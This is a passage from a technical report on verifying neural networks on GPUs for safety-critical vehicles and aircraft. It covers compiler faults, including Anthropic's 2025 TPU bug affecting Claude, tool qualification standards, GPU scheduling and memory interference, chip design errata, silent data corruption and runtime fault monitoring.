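Researchers also disagree about what counts as a fault. One of the campaign's examples adds up a set of probabilities and rounds the total down to a whole number. The compiler replaced the sum with 1, its value in exact arithmetic, but in floating-point arithmetic the sum can be slightly below 1 and round down to 0. The campaign counted the compiled result as wrong, whereas Liu and colleagues dismissed a very similar pattern as a false alarm. The disagreement hardly matters for a safety function, because a network whose decision depends on such a difference is badly designed.

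### A compiler fault that reached users

In 2025, a fault in XLA, the graph compiler for Google's TPUs (accelerators for neural networks), affected Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. Anthropic runs Claude on several kinds of chip, including TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, describes the fault in detail.

Claude writes text by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random from the most probable. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the TPU version occasionally dropped the most probable token, even at the setting that should always select it. They added a workaround.

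They later traced this problem to a difference in precision. Claude calculated the probabilities in the 16-bit format bfloat16, but XLA's default settings allow it to convert some operations to 32 bits, which the TPU's vector unit handles natively. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable therefore ran at different precision and sometimes produced different results. The compiler option was working as intended, so this was a configuration fault.

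In late August 2025, the engineers deployed code that corrected the mismatch. They also removed the workaround, which they thought was no longer necessary, but it had been hiding a second fault in the compiler. Claude used a fast, approximate search for the most probable tokens, which was supposed to make mistakes only among the least probable ones. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, the compiled search sometimes returned completely wrong results.

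The fault was hard to find because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before and after the search, and on whether debugging tools were switched on. The same request could succeed once and fail the next time. Two unrelated faults were degrading Claude's answers during the same weeks, so users' complaints didn't suggest a single cause. Anthropic's regular evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

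The engineers eventually had a small program that reproduced the fault on TPUs but gave correct results on CPUs. They withdrew the new code for the model Claude Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and, after users reported matching problems with Opus 3, for that model on 12 September. They could not reproduce the fault on Sonnet 4 but withdrew the code there too as a precaution. Anthropic also switched to an exact search, which was only slightly less efficient.

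A car's pedestrian detector could fail in the same way as Claude, even though it doesn't select tokens, because a correct change in one part of the software can activate a dormant compiler fault in another. Developers therefore have to retest the whole compiled network after every change. They have to test the version they will install, because debugging tools can make a fault disappear. Average scores are too coarse for these tests. Anthropic relied on complaints to reveal its fault, but carmakers can't, because the first sign of a fault might be a collision.

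### Qualifying the compiler as a tool

Safety standards treat compilers as tools and require more evidence for a tool if its mistakes could reach the product unnoticed. Under ISO 26262, developers assess whether a malfunction of the tool could introduce a fault into the vehicle or hide one, which is clearly possible with a graph compiler, and how likely they are to prevent or detect the malfunction. If they are very likely to do so, the tool receives tool confidence level 1 (TCL1) and needs no qualification. Otherwise, it receives TCL2 or TCL3, and the developers must qualify it.

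The standard gives four ways to qualify a tool. Developers can show that it has worked well in earlier projects, assess its supplier's development process, validate it against its requirements, or use a tool developed under a safety standard. For TCL3 tools at ASIL C and D, the standard recommends the last two most strongly. Experience from earlier projects is weak evidence for graph compilers, because new versions appear often and each network uses a different combination of optimisations.

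IEC 61508 puts compilers in its strictest class of development tools, T3, which covers tools whose output becomes part of the executable program. Developers need evidence that such a tool conforms to its specification. Without it, they must control the failures that faults in the tool could cause.

A manufacturer can justify a lower tool confidence level with strong tests of the compiled network. It can then check that one network instead of qualifying the compiler for all possible networks. Because there are many silent faults, the manufacturer would have to show that its tests detect them, for example by planting faults in the compiler's output.

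For road vehicles, clause 15 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers "Confidence in use of AI development frameworks and software tools", according to exida's (2025) overview of the document. Including frameworks makes sense because 10 of the 72 faults found with NNSmith were in PyTorch's exporter, which runs before the graph compiler receives the model.

TensorRT's builder is a development tool, but its runtime and the selected kernels go into the vehicle, where they have to meet the requirements for product software. NVIDIA offers a separate safety runtime for its DRIVE vehicle platform. Developers who use it have to set the builder to a restricted mode that supports only certain layers and number formats. An assessor then has less code to examine, and fewer unusual combinations can occur. However, neither the restriction nor a certificate for the platform shows that the builder translated a particular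 network correctly.

### What the compiled network has to preserve

SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aviation standards, are jointly drafting a standard that directly addresses this translation, under the names ARP6983 and ED-324. Its main objective for implementation is semantics preservation, according to *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation*. The program on the final hardware must therefore keep the meaning of the trained model.

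The standard is late. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), an August 2025 presentation by the SAE International and EUROCAE committee, gave a publication target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. In early December 2026 the standard was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave a target of 31 December 2026. The first issue will cover only networks that are trained on labelled examples and do not keep learning in operation. It will apply up to development assurance level C, the middle of aviation's five levels, so it excludes functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

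The presentation also states that the hardware beneath the network, including graphics processors, is "treated as random hardware". Design faults in a GPU are systematic, so that wording doesn't fit them. Developers would presumably have to handle them under DO-254, aviation's existing hardware standard.

To preserve a model's meaning, engineers first need to know exactly what the model file specifies. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre et al., 2025) distinguishes four levels of detail. SL0 contains only the mathematical formulas. SL1 adds the number formats and what happens when a result doesn't fit, for example when an 8-bit integer with a maximum of 127 has to store 127 + 1. SL2 fixes the order of all elementary operations and the approximations for functions such as the exponential. SL3 assigns the operations to hardware, including registers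 and rounding, and matches the original bit for bit.

ONNX more or less reaches SL0, but some of its operator definitions lack critical details, and it doesn't define results outside the range of a number format. These gaps can affect even basic operations such as integer division. Dividing −7 by 2 gives −3 or −4, depending on the direction of rounding, so two compilers can produce different results if ONNX doesn't specify the direction. The ONNX project resolved a long-standing ambiguity about integer division only in a 2026 release, according to LF AI & Data, the foundation that hosts it.

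The working group SONNX, whose members include Airbus, Thales and the French aerospace research centre ONERA, is writing a safety-related profile of ONNX to close such gaps. The profile describes each operator in words, in formulas and by example. *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, a collection of code from this work, adds two formal specifications for some operators, one of the mathematical meaning and one of a concrete implementation. A theorem prover shows that the implementation matches the meaning, and engineers can then generate C code from the implementation.

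This code is too slow and simple to replace a GPU library, but Critical Software, a member of the group, proposes using it as a trusted reference for testing optimised code. That would remove a weakness of NNSmith's method, which assumes that PyTorch's output is correct. So far, the collection's only complete network is a logistic regression, which is far simpler than a camera network.

### Comparing the program with the model

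Engineers can run the trained model and the compiled program on the same inputs and compare the outputs. ISO 26262 calls this a back-to-back test and highly recommends it at ASIL C and D for software developed from models. The test needs a rounding tolerance, which Valot and colleagues derive from the accuracy the system needs.

Let f be the true value, f₁ the trained model's output and f₂ the compiled program's output. For every input,

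|f₂ − f| ≤ |f₁ − f| + |f₂ − f₁|

Valot and colleagues calculated how much compilation can acceptably change the outputs of a network that estimates a helicopter's weight. The trained model's average error was 0.053 and the system could accept 0.07, so each output could change by up to 0.017. They calculated such a margin for eight measures of accuracy, and the smallest was 0.008.

On 4,288 test inputs, C code for an embedded processor differed from the trained model by at most 0.0000007. On a server, the difference was up to 0.003 with binary16 arithmetic, which was acceptable, and up to 0.02 with bfloat16, which was too large. Any tolerance between 0.0000007 and 0.008 would have accepted the C code. A developer should choose one near the lower end, because a difference of 0.005 could come from a fault even though it would meet the accuracy requirement.

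The comparison doesn't need labelled data, so engineers can add as many inputs as they have time to run. Untested inputs remain a risk, and Valot and colleagues suggest that future work could prove a bound instead of sampling inputs. The reference calculation should also use different software from the compiled program. If both call the same version of cuDNN, a fault in the library may change both outputs in the same way.

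Translation validation uses proof instead of testing. After each compilation, a separate tool tries to prove that the output program is equivalent to the input. The proof covers only that compilation, so the compiler itself does not have to be proved correct. For TVM's faulty simplification, a solver could quickly find the counterexample x = 7. Fixed array sizes make the proof easier, and most networks in vehicles have them.

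This has largely not been achieved yet for whole neural networks on GPUs. The equivalence proofs for single kernels described earlier ignore rounding or require a restricted structure, and a proof for a complete network would have to link hundreds of them. The tool also needs access to the intermediate code, which closed compilers don't provide.

### Generators of readable code

Developers can also avoid the optimising graph compiler. ACETONE, a generator from ONERA, translates each layer of a trained network into plain sequential C code that a reviewer can compare with the layer's formula. The code performs only the operations in the model description, and its results differ from those of the training framework only by numerical error. Aït-Aïssa, Carle and colleagues (2026) explain in *Extension of ACETONE C code generator for multi-core architectures* that analysis tools can also estimate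 the code's worst-case execution time, the longest it could take to run.

These advantages come with slower execution. The original ACETONE uses a single CPU core, and the extension spreads layers over several cores according to a fixed schedule. But many networks are simple chains of layers, so their developers first have to split layers into parallel branches by hand. The timing analysis accounts for competition between cores for memory only by adding a safety margin. Aït-Aïssa and colleagues recommend the approach for small and medium-sized networks, and note that aviation is not yet ready to use dedicated accelerators.

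The generators also support only some operators. Valot and colleagues always had to adapt the exported ONNX file before a generator would accept it. None of the generators they considered supported a central operator in the helicopter weight network, so they rebuilt that model by hand in Scade, a tool for certified software. Each manual step can introduce a new mistake, which the back-to-back test has to catch. Newer generators may need fewer manual steps, and emmtrix's *ONNX Community Meetup 2026* (2026) describes one intended to pass all of ONNX's standard operator tests.

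The same idea can work for GPUs. *Formal description of ML models for unambiguous implementation* extends a model format to also record how the work is divided, and shows a CUDA implementation on NVIDIA's Xavier, a chip for vehicles and robots. The open-source tool Aidge includes ACETONE's approach and records each change from the trained model to the final code, according to *W03 Reconciling Implementation Performance and Confidence in Machine Learning*, the programme of a 2026 DATE workshop. For a large neural network that processes camera images, readable code will probably be too slow without the GPU's matrix units. It is more promising for small networks, or as an independent reference for testing the fast version.

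### What users can check in a closed library

Without the source code of cuDNN, cuBLAS or TensorRT, users can't review the code, measure branch coverage or apply the proof tools that find data races. When they do find a fault, its cause is hard to determine. For TensorRT, Liu and colleagues had to count bug reports instead of code fixes, and they could not classify 4 of the 10 faults they found.

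However, a manufacturer doesn't need to verify the whole library. A finished network calls a limited number of kernels, each with fixed array sizes, and developers can record which ones run. If a fault depends only on array sizes, as the cuBLAS fault did, it will occur in a given layer either every time or never. Testing each layer at its real size therefore gives the manufacturer a good chance of finding the fault, whereas the library's supplier would have to test every size a customer might choose.

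As described earlier, small whole numbers make these tests exact for ordinary matrix multiplication. Repeating the tests with new random values makes them more likely to detect a fault. If each input is a random whole number from −3 to 3, a given product has a 13/49 chance of being zero, or about 27 per cent. A kernel that always leaves out one product in one output has the same chance of passing a single test, but only about two chances in a million of passing ten independent tests.

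This calculation assumes that the fault occurs regardless of data and timing. Races, faults triggered only by extreme values, and faults that occur only under load require other tests, such as repeated runs on a busy GPU with real camera images. To detect stray writes, though not stray reads, users can also place known values in memory on either side of an array and check afterwards whether the kernel has overwritten them.

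The supplier's list of known faults is also useful. NVIDIA describes the cuBLAS fault precisely enough for a user to check whether the network contains any of the affected sizes, although the number of pieces that the library chose may be harder to find out. A network that matches nothing on the list may still be affected by faults that nobody has found yet.

If this evidence isn't enough, developers can replace the closed kernels for critical layers with open ones, for example from CUTLASS. They can then review the code and use the race checkers and equivalence proofs, but they also become responsible for its correctness. For a large network, a reasonable compromise is to keep the closed library, freeze its version and the compiled file, and test every layer and the complete network on the target chip. Such tests can support the claim that this build computes the trained function, but the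 standards also require evidence about the supplier's development process, which the tests don't provide.

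## Undocumented scheduling, shared memory and design faults in the chip

A compiled network can calculate the right numbers and still fail because they arrive too late. If a car's braking system needs the output of its pedestrian detector within 30 milliseconds of each camera image, a detector that takes 45 milliseconds has failed. Engineers therefore need to know the detector's worst-case execution time.

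For a simple processor, engineers can derive this time from the program and the manufacturer's specifications of the caches, buses and memory. On a GPU, it also depends on what else is running and on scheduling rules that manufacturers have mostly not published. Interference occurs when one task changes the timing of another through shared hardware. If the system's design lets interference cause a missed deadline, the fault is systematic, because an identical car with the same workload can miss the same deadline.

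### The path of a kernel launch

A kernel passes through several queues before any of its threads run:

1. The CPU program puts the kernel into a stream, a queue whose operations run in order.
2. The CUDA library writes a launch command into a channel, a command queue in memory that the GPU can read.
3. The GPU takes commands from the channels of one program at a time, following a schedule called a runlist.
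4. A task management unit sorts the waiting kernels by priority and then by arrival.
5. A work distribution unit assigns the kernel's blocks to multiprocessors that have enough free threads, registers and shared memory.

The driver sets up the channels when a program starts. Later launches bypass the driver, which makes them fast but hard to monitor. NVIDIA has not published a full description of this launch path. In *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs* (2023), Bakita and Anderson reconstructed its last two steps from patents, which they checked against open-source driver code and their own experiments.

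A kernel can be delayed at every step. *Hardware Compute Partitioning on NVIDIA GPUs for Composable Systems* (Bakita and Anderson, 2025) gives an example in which three programs take turns on the GPU in slices of 2 milliseconds. A network that needs 5 milliseconds of GPU time needs three slices. If it has just missed its turn, it waits 4 milliseconds before each slice and finishes after 17 milliseconds, not counting the time for switching between programs. *GCAPS* (2024) explains that switching takes time because the GPU has to save its large register files and flush its caches. The driver for NVIDIA's embedded chips gives every program slices of the same length, however urgent the program is.

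### Scheduling rules inferred from outside

In 2017, Amert, Otterness and colleagues worked out many of the scheduling rules by experiment in *GPU Scheduling on the NVIDIA TX2*. The TX2, a small computer that NVIDIA marketed for autonomous machines, had two multiprocessors. They wrote kernels whose blocks did nothing except run for one second, and recorded when and on which multiprocessor each block started and finished. They varied the number and size of the blocks and the order of the launches until they had a set of rules that explained every result.

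Experiments showed that only the kernel at the head of the queue can send blocks to the multiprocessors. In one experiment, this kernel had six blocks of 768 threads. Each of the two multiprocessors had room for 2,048 threads, so four blocks started and two had to wait. A smaller kernel from another stream would have fit in the remaining space, but it had to wait because it was behind the large one in the queue. A short, urgent kernel can therefore wait for a long one even when part of the GPU is idle.

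Giving the urgent kernel's stream a higher priority helps, but its blocks must still wait for running blocks to finish. Priorities had no effect between separate processes, which the TX2 ran in alternating time slices. Amert and colleagues concluded that timing analysis might be possible if all GPU work came from one process, but that scheduling became less predictable with several processes. Most GPU programs at the time used separate processes.

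They also acknowledged that experiments from outside can never establish a scheduler's behaviour with certainty. Seven years later, Bakita and Anderson showed in *Demystifying NVIDIA GPU Internals to Enable Reliable GPU Management* that one of the rules was incomplete. They had written a tool that reads the scheduler's state directly from the GPU's registers, and they used it on nine GPUs, including the Jetson Orin, NVIDIA's embedded computer for robots.

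The missing condition was the number of channels. By default, a program on a desktop GPU has eight channels for kernels. When the researchers launched kernels in nine streams, the ninth stream had to wait for a channel, although the GPU had room for its work. With one more channel, all nine ran at once. Embedded boards had fewer usable channels, two on the Jetson Xavier and four on the Orin. A developer who tests on a desktop GPU could therefore miss a delay that occurs in the vehicle.

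The finding matters because other researchers had built timing guarantees on the incomplete rules. Bakita and Anderson showed that three published methods could give unsafe results:

- One method calculates response times on the assumption that kernels start in the order of their launch. With ten streams and eight channels, the tenth kernel could start before the ninth.
- A method for interrupting less urgent programs assumed that the GPU has only one runlist. This was true of the TX2, but the Xavier has a separate runlist for copying data, so an interrupted program could continue copying and delay the urgent one.
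- A method that lets programs reserve parts of the GPU assumed that its copy engines work independently. On the RTX 6000 Ada, sending images to the GPU made copies in the other direction take about twice as long, because two apparently separate engines shared hardware.

All three methods came from research groups with long experience of GPU scheduling. A car maker that relies on its own experiments could easily make a similar mistake.

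### Documentation that does not match the chip

Official documentation would be a better basis for timing analysis, but it has contained errors. *Avoiding Pitfalls when Using NVIDIA GPUs for Real-Time Tasks in Autonomous Systems* (Yang, Otterness and colleagues, 2018) compared NVIDIA's descriptions of CUDA functions with their behaviour on several generations of GPU. The documentation listed five kinds of operation as preventing kernels in different streams from running at the same time, but only one of them did so in the tests.

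The documentation's more dangerous error was omitting two effects of `cudaFree`, which releases GPU memory. When one task called it, the call waited until all earlier GPU work had finished. When another task tried to launch a kernel during this wait, it was also held up on the CPU, although CUDA launches are supposed to return immediately. An engineer who calculated the second task's worst-case time from the documentation would have left out the delay caused by the first task.

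Small programming mistakes can have similar effects. Yang and colleagues once left out the last argument in a function call, the one that specifies the stream. CUDA then used the default stream, which waits for work in the others, and the researchers got inconsistent timings for months. The compiler gave no warning because the argument is optional.

They also measured how much a program's organisation affects its timing. On a GPU with its own memory, they ran four copies of the same image-processing program at once, each on 1,000 video frames. The copies ran as separate processes, as separate processes under NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service (MPS), which lets kernels from several processes run at the same time, or as threads of one process. The table shows the median and longest time per frame, in milliseconds.

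| Program | Separate processes | Separate processes with MPS | One process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature tracking | 0.96 / 5.64 | 1.09 / 14.73 | 2.68 / 31.11 |
| Line and circle detection | 5.7 / 13.56 | 3.18 / 18.35 | 8.94 / 58.65 |
| Depth from two cameras | 24.77 / 75.13 | 24.41 / 59.73 | 18.95 / 125.96 |

The option that was fastest on a typical frame was often not the safest. For depth from two cameras, a single process had the lowest median delay but by far the longest maximum delay. These maximums come from a limited test, so the true worst case could be longer.

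The GPUs in this study are now old, and NVIDIA may have changed the software since then. Yang and colleagues warn that an update can invalidate their findings, which is a problem for anyone who relies on such measurements. Bakita and Anderson's tests in 2024 included newer chips and still revealed undocumented delays. On one desktop GPU, starting another CUDA program disturbed running kernels for about 100 milliseconds, long enough for a system that processes 30 images per second to miss three.

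### Interference through shared memory

Kernels that run on different multiprocessors can still slow each other down, because they share a cache and the path to main memory. *PairSight* (2026) approximates the running time of one operator of a network as

T ≈ T_compute + N_miss (L_base + Q_shared)

Here T_compute is the time for the arithmetic, and N_miss is the number of memory accesses that miss the cache. L_base is how long each such access takes on an otherwise idle GPU, and Q_shared is the extra time spent queuing behind other traffic.

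Suppose, for illustration, that an operator needs 8 milliseconds for arithmetic and has 20,000 cache misses of 0.2 microseconds each. Running alone, it takes 12 milliseconds. If other traffic adds 0.3 microseconds to each miss, the time rises to 18 milliseconds, although neither the operator nor its input has changed. Real operators can continue calculating while they wait for some of their data, so those with a lot of arithmetic slow down less. In measurements on about 7,700 pairs of operators, *PairSight* identified the shared cache and main memory as the main source of interference.

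Chips for cars and robots usually combine the CPU and GPU and give them the same main memory. *Ripple* (2026) measured the effect of this sharing on NVIDIA's GB10, which has this layout but is not an automotive chip. A CPU program read about 150 gigabytes per second while the GPU's data fitted into the GPU's own cache, but only about 85 when it did not. The average time for a single CPU memory access rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds. A CPU task making 10,000 such accesses one after another would need 2.8 milliseconds instead of 1.3.

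Recent tests on Jetson boards show that the slowdown also depends on the software and the CPU. The Jetson Orin uses the same chip family as NVIDIA's Orin computers for cars. *Architecture Dependent Temporal Observability Under Deployment Interference in Edge Inference Systems* (2026) compares TensorRT and ONNX Runtime running the same image classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano. Memory pressure mainly lengthened the slowest runs in one runtime, while it shifted the other's timing to a different pattern. A timing margin set for one runtime may therefore be wrong for the other.

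*Profiling Concurrent Vision Inference Workloads on NVIDIA Jetson* (2025) found that execution took roughly twice as long once the number of inference processes exceeded half the number of CPU cores. Part of the delay came from launching kernels and restarting CPU threads, which a timing analysis of the GPU alone would leave out.

Whether a test reveals interference also depends on the network used. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* reports that four copies of the small network ResNet18 did not interfere with each other on a Jetson Orin AGX, because they left much of the GPU unused. Power can also be a shared resource. The researchers moved their tests to this board from the smaller Orin Nano to rule out the effect of the Nano's tighter power limit.

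### Why a measured maximum is not a worst case

Engineers often estimate a program's worst-case time by running it many times and adding a margin to the longest result. If a detector's longest run took 20 milliseconds, a 20 per cent margin would set the limit at 24 milliseconds. A second program that slowed the detector down by half would push it past that limit. Bakita and Anderson cite an extreme case from earlier research in which two tasks on the same multiprocessor ran up to 100 times slower, which would turn 20 milliseconds into two seconds.

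No reasonable margin covers such a slowdown, so a claimed worst-case time is valid only when the program runs alongside a stated set of other programs. Adding a network that reads road signs can invalidate the worst-case time claimed for the pedestrian detector, even if nobody has changed the detector. The timing tests therefore have to include every program that can run at the same time, each with its heaviest possible workload.

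Testers can also look for bad combinations of programs deliberately. *Making Powerful Enemies on NVIDIA GPUs*, by Yandrofski, Chen and colleagues, studies "enemy" programs, which are designed to compete with the program under test for the same resources. If an enemy program makes the detector miss its deadline, the claim that the detector always meets it is wrong. But a worse combination may exist even if the detector meets its deadline in every test, because nobody outside NVIDIA has a complete list of the shared resources.

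### Partitioning and its limits

Partitioning gives each program its own part of the hardware to prevent interference. MPS can limit a program to a percentage of the GPU, but Bakita and Anderson found in 2025 that this limit doesn't reserve any particular multiprocessors. In one of their tests, three programs each had a limit of 50 per cent. When one finished, the remaining two stayed on the same half of the GPU and left the other half idle. Under MPS, an out-of-bounds memory access in one program can also crash all the others.

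Multi-Instance GPU (MIG), another NVIDIA feature, divides the hardware more strictly and gives each partition its own path to memory. However, it allows only a few fixed partition sizes, and Bakita and Anderson measured an overhead of 6 to 15 per cent. In 2025 they described it as limited to top data-centre GPUs, though NVIDIA now also lists it for Jetson Thor, its newer computer for robots. The partitions may still not be fully separate, since earlier research cited in *An Online Fragmentation-Aware Scheduler for Managing GPU-Sharing Workloads on Multi-Instance GPUs* (2025) found that they share the last level of a cache for memory addresses.

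Bakita and Anderson developed a tool that assigns programs to specific multiprocessors. It uses a little-known field in the data that describes each kernel to the GPU, and it requires no changes to the programs. In their test with three programs, it avoided the overlap that occurred under MPS. But it depends on an undocumented CUDA function that NVIDIA could change in any release, which makes the tool hard to defend in a safety case.

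Separating the multiprocessors also doesn't separate the memory traffic. When *Ripple* restricted a GPU workload on the GB10 to 16 of 48 multiprocessors, the workload's memory traffic fell by only 8 per cent. Partitioning a cache can even make a program slower. On the CPU side of NVIDIA's Orin, *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found that two ways of dividing the cache slowed a vision program more than leaving the cache undivided. Placing the competing programs on different groups of CPU cores worked much better.

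Chips of the same model can also differ internally. Large chips often have manufacturing defects, so NVIDIA switches off the defective parts and sells the chip as a smaller model. Bakita and Anderson found in 2023 that two GTX 1060 chips with the same number of working units could have them in different places. A partition that keeps two programs in separate sections of one chip may therefore put them in the same section of another, and timing tests on one chip may not represent every vehicle that uses that model.

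The simplest alternative is to let only one program use the GPU at a time. NVIDIA's operating system for vehicles, DRIVE OS, includes a task manager that works this way. This wastes capacity. The object detector YOLOv2, for example, used on average only 40 per cent of the multiprocessors on one desktop GPU. Exclusive use also doesn't stop the CPU from competing for memory. For a safety function, the loss of capacity is probably worth accepting, because exclusive use removes many of the hidden interactions and leaves engineers with fewer to test.

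### What aviation asks for multi-core processors

Aviation authorities have written guidance for a similar problem on CPUs. The European regulator EASA published AMC 20-193 in 2022, and the US Federal Aviation Administration published the corresponding AC 20-193 in 2024. The documents describe one acceptable way to show that a processor with two or more active cores is suitable for software at levels A to C, the three most demanding in aviation.

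The applicant must identify the chip's interference channels, the properties through which one program can disturb another, and verify a way to control each one. The applicant must also show that the programs together don't need more memory bandwidth or other resources than the chip can supply. The applicant must then show by testing that every program has enough time to finish while all the others run in the final configuration. If the chip and its operating system robustly isolate the programs from one another, the applicant can determine each program's worst-case time separately.

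The guidance has no objectives specifically for a GPU's internal schedulers. However, a GPU that shares memory with CPU cores can delay the software running on them, so the applicant can hardly leave it out of the analysis of interference channels. Extending the same objectives to programs within the GPU would be logical but would require information that NVIDIA has not published. The failures of the three timing methods show how easily an outside analyst can overlook a channel.

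Wagle, Anderson and colleagues, who include engineers from the self-driving company WeRide, argue that the car industry has relied on CUDA and other components made for uses without safety requirements, without fully understanding their timing.

### Mistakes in the chip's design

A chip can also calculate the wrong result because of a mistake in its design. The best-known example is Intel's Pentium processor of 1994. Its division unit used a table with five missing entries, so every chip with this design gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382.

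Manufacturers record known design mistakes in lists called errata, often with a software workaround. Some lists are public, while others are available only to customers under a confidentiality agreement. Outsiders sometimes find traces of an erratum in a chip's configuration. In 2024, Bakita and Anderson reported that one of the copy engines on the RTX 2080 Ti was unused because of a hardware erratum. If the manufacturer disables the faulty part, users avoid the fault but lose some performance. A driver workaround gives less protection because every update must keep it in place.

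Chip makers work hard to find design faults before production. Engineers write the design in a hardware description language and simulate it with large numbers of random instructions, comparing the results with those of a separate reference model. They measure which parts of the design the tests have exercised, and use formal proofs to check units such as multipliers. Because simulation is slow, they also load the design onto reprogrammable chips to run longer programs. Finally, they test the first chips produced.

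Verification before production is far from complete. In a 2024 industry survey by the Wilson Research Group and Siemens, only 14 per cent of chip projects reported success with the first manufactured version. Companies normally correct the faults they find before selling the product, so the figure doesn't show how many remain in the chips they sell.

GPU users can't repeat this work because the manufacturer keeps the circuit description, the reference model and most of the test results confidential. Testing the finished chip can't replace it. A single instruction that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, and testing them all at a trillion per second would take about seven months. That test would still cover only one instruction in isolation, so it would miss some design mistakes that appear only when particular operations occur close together. As with a closed library,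 users can realistically test only what their own network uses and check it against the supplier's errata.

### Defective chips that repeat the same wrong answer

A manufacturing defect or wear can make one chip calculate incorrectly without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. Some defective chips give the same wrong answer whenever they receive the same input, much as a chip with a design fault would.

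The evidence comes mainly from data centres, where operators can compare thousands of supposedly identical machines. In 2025, researchers from Harvard and Amazon trained language models on machines that had failed Amazon's fleet tests. The errors in individual calculations were mostly small, but training could still end with different weights than on healthy machines. Meta reported in 2024 that 54 days of training Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions, six of which it attributed to silent data corruption. There may have been more cases, because corruption can go unnoticed without interrupting training.

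Larger studies have examined CPUs. Alibaba reported in 2023 that about 3.6 in every 10,000 of its more than one million processors had such defects. This rate doesn't apply directly to GPUs in cars, which have different workloads, temperatures and production tests. In 2021, Google described a processor core that made matching mistakes when encrypting and decrypting data, so the data looked correct on that core but was unreadable on any other. In the same year, Meta described a core that calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156, which caused files to go missing.

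To classify such a fault, engineers have to find its cause. A damaged circuit in one chip counts as a random hardware fault, however regularly the wrong answer appears, and replacing the chip removes it. Comparing the chip's output with that of a healthy second chip would reveal the fault. But if a weakness in the manufacturing process affects a whole batch, the fault is systematic under IEC 61508, because only a change to the process can eliminate it. Two chips from that batch might fail in the same way, so comparing their outputs might not reveal the fault.

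Repeating a calculation on the same chip is therefore a weak check for either kind of fault. On Google's core, encrypting and decrypting the data again would have confirmed the wrong result. Running a calculation twice on one GPU can detect a persistent defect only if the second run uses different hardware within that GPU or a different calculation.

### What wide use and regular structure support

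Supporters of commercial GPUs argue that these chips may be better tested than a custom chip for one safety system. Millions of people use them for many different programs, and their makers can afford larger verification teams than makers of specialised products. GPUs also contain many copies of the same multiprocessor, so engineers can concentrate on verifying one design in depth, and every program that uses any copy exercises that design.

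This argument works well for common operations with visible results. If ordinary matrix multiplication often failed on a popular GPU, somebody would almost certainly have noticed. A custom chip with a few thousand users starts with much less such evidence, so its maker would have to compensate with a simpler design or more thorough verification.

The argument is weaker for rare conditions and silent errors. The size-dependent cuBLAS fault remained in widely used software for at least sixteen months, and a design mistake that affects equally few calculations could also go unnoticed. A car's GPU may also operate with safety features, temperatures and combinations of programs that are uncommon elsewhere. The regular structure also has a drawback, because a mistake in the multiprocessor's design is present in every copy.

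Wide use provides even less evidence about timing. A chatbot user won't notice a delay of 50 milliseconds, and a data centre can tolerate occasional slow responses if the average is fast enough. In a braking system with a 30-millisecond deadline, a single slow response can miss the deadline, so developers still have to measure delays on the vehicle's own chip with its complete workload.

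## Detecting and containing faults while the system runs

A common way to control faults during operation is to run two channels, each a complete path from input to output, and compare their results. Suppose each channel fails once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion when the system has to act. If the channels fail independently, both fail on the same demand once in 100 million. But if all their failures come from a software fault they share, they fail together once in 10,000 demands, so adding the second channel doesn't reduce the failure rate.

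If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and even 1 per cent of those failures come from a shared fault, both channels fail together about once in a million demands, a hundred times as often as if their failures were independent.

A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly redundant channels from a single cause. The cause can be a software fault, but it can also be in the hardware. *SafeLS* (2023), which describes a pair of processor cores that run the same program, points out that a fault in the clock or power supply can reach every copy. The usual remedy is diversity, which means making the copies differ so that one cause leads to different errors. Running one copy slightly later than the other can be enough to protect against a brief voltage drop, but it doesn't help against a wrong loop limit, because the limit is still wrong when the second copy runs.

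### Plausibility limits

A plausibility check compares a result with limits it should never exceed. For example, a pedestrian can't move 20 metres between two camera images taken 33 milliseconds apart. Developers can also set limits on the values inside a network.

Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, recorded the largest values that each layer of three image classifiers produced for about 143,000 training images. They then flipped bits and raised an alarm whenever a layer exceeded its recorded range. In the classifier ResNet-50, flipping one bit in a weight made 1.8 per cent of the previously correct classifications wrong. The classification was wrong in 99.7 per cent of cases with an alarm and in about one in 20,000 without one.

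The method works well because most weights are close to zero. The highest exponent bit of such a number is 0, and changing it to 1 produces an enormous value. Flips of this bit accounted for 99.8 per cent of the wrong classifications caused by bit flips in the weights of ResNet-50.

Software faults often produce ordinary-looking numbers. A kernel that leaves out one of 4,096 products, or reads a neighbouring memory cell, will usually return a value well within the plausibility limits. The compiler fault that affected Claude produced ordinary but wrong tokens. Plausibility limits can still detect software faults that cause infinities, undefined values or impossible movements. Because their thresholds come from sample images, an unusual but valid scene can also cause a false alarm.

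### Time-outs and program-flow monitoring

A time-out raises an alarm if a result has not arrived by its deadline. The timer should run outside the GPU, for example on a separate microcontroller, because a GPU that hangs can't report that it has stopped. Time-outs detect delays from competing memory traffic as well as kernels that hang because of barrier divergence. They can't detect a wrong result that arrives on time.

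The system also needs time to react. ISO 26262 limits this with the fault-tolerant time interval, the longest permitted time between a fault and either a correct output or a safe state. If the interval is 200 milliseconds and the brakes need 120 milliseconds to respond, the alarm has to come within 80 milliseconds of the fault. Each result should also carry the number of the image it belongs to, because a program could otherwise mistake an old result in memory for a new one.

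Program-flow monitoring checks whether a program ran its steps in the right order. The program records a number at each checkpoint, and a monitor compares the sequence with the expected one. This suits a compiled network, which usually runs the same list of kernels for every image. The CPU can check that it launched all of them and that each finished without an error. The monitor could also detect a program that continued after failing to load its weights, or inference software that chose different kernels without reporting it.

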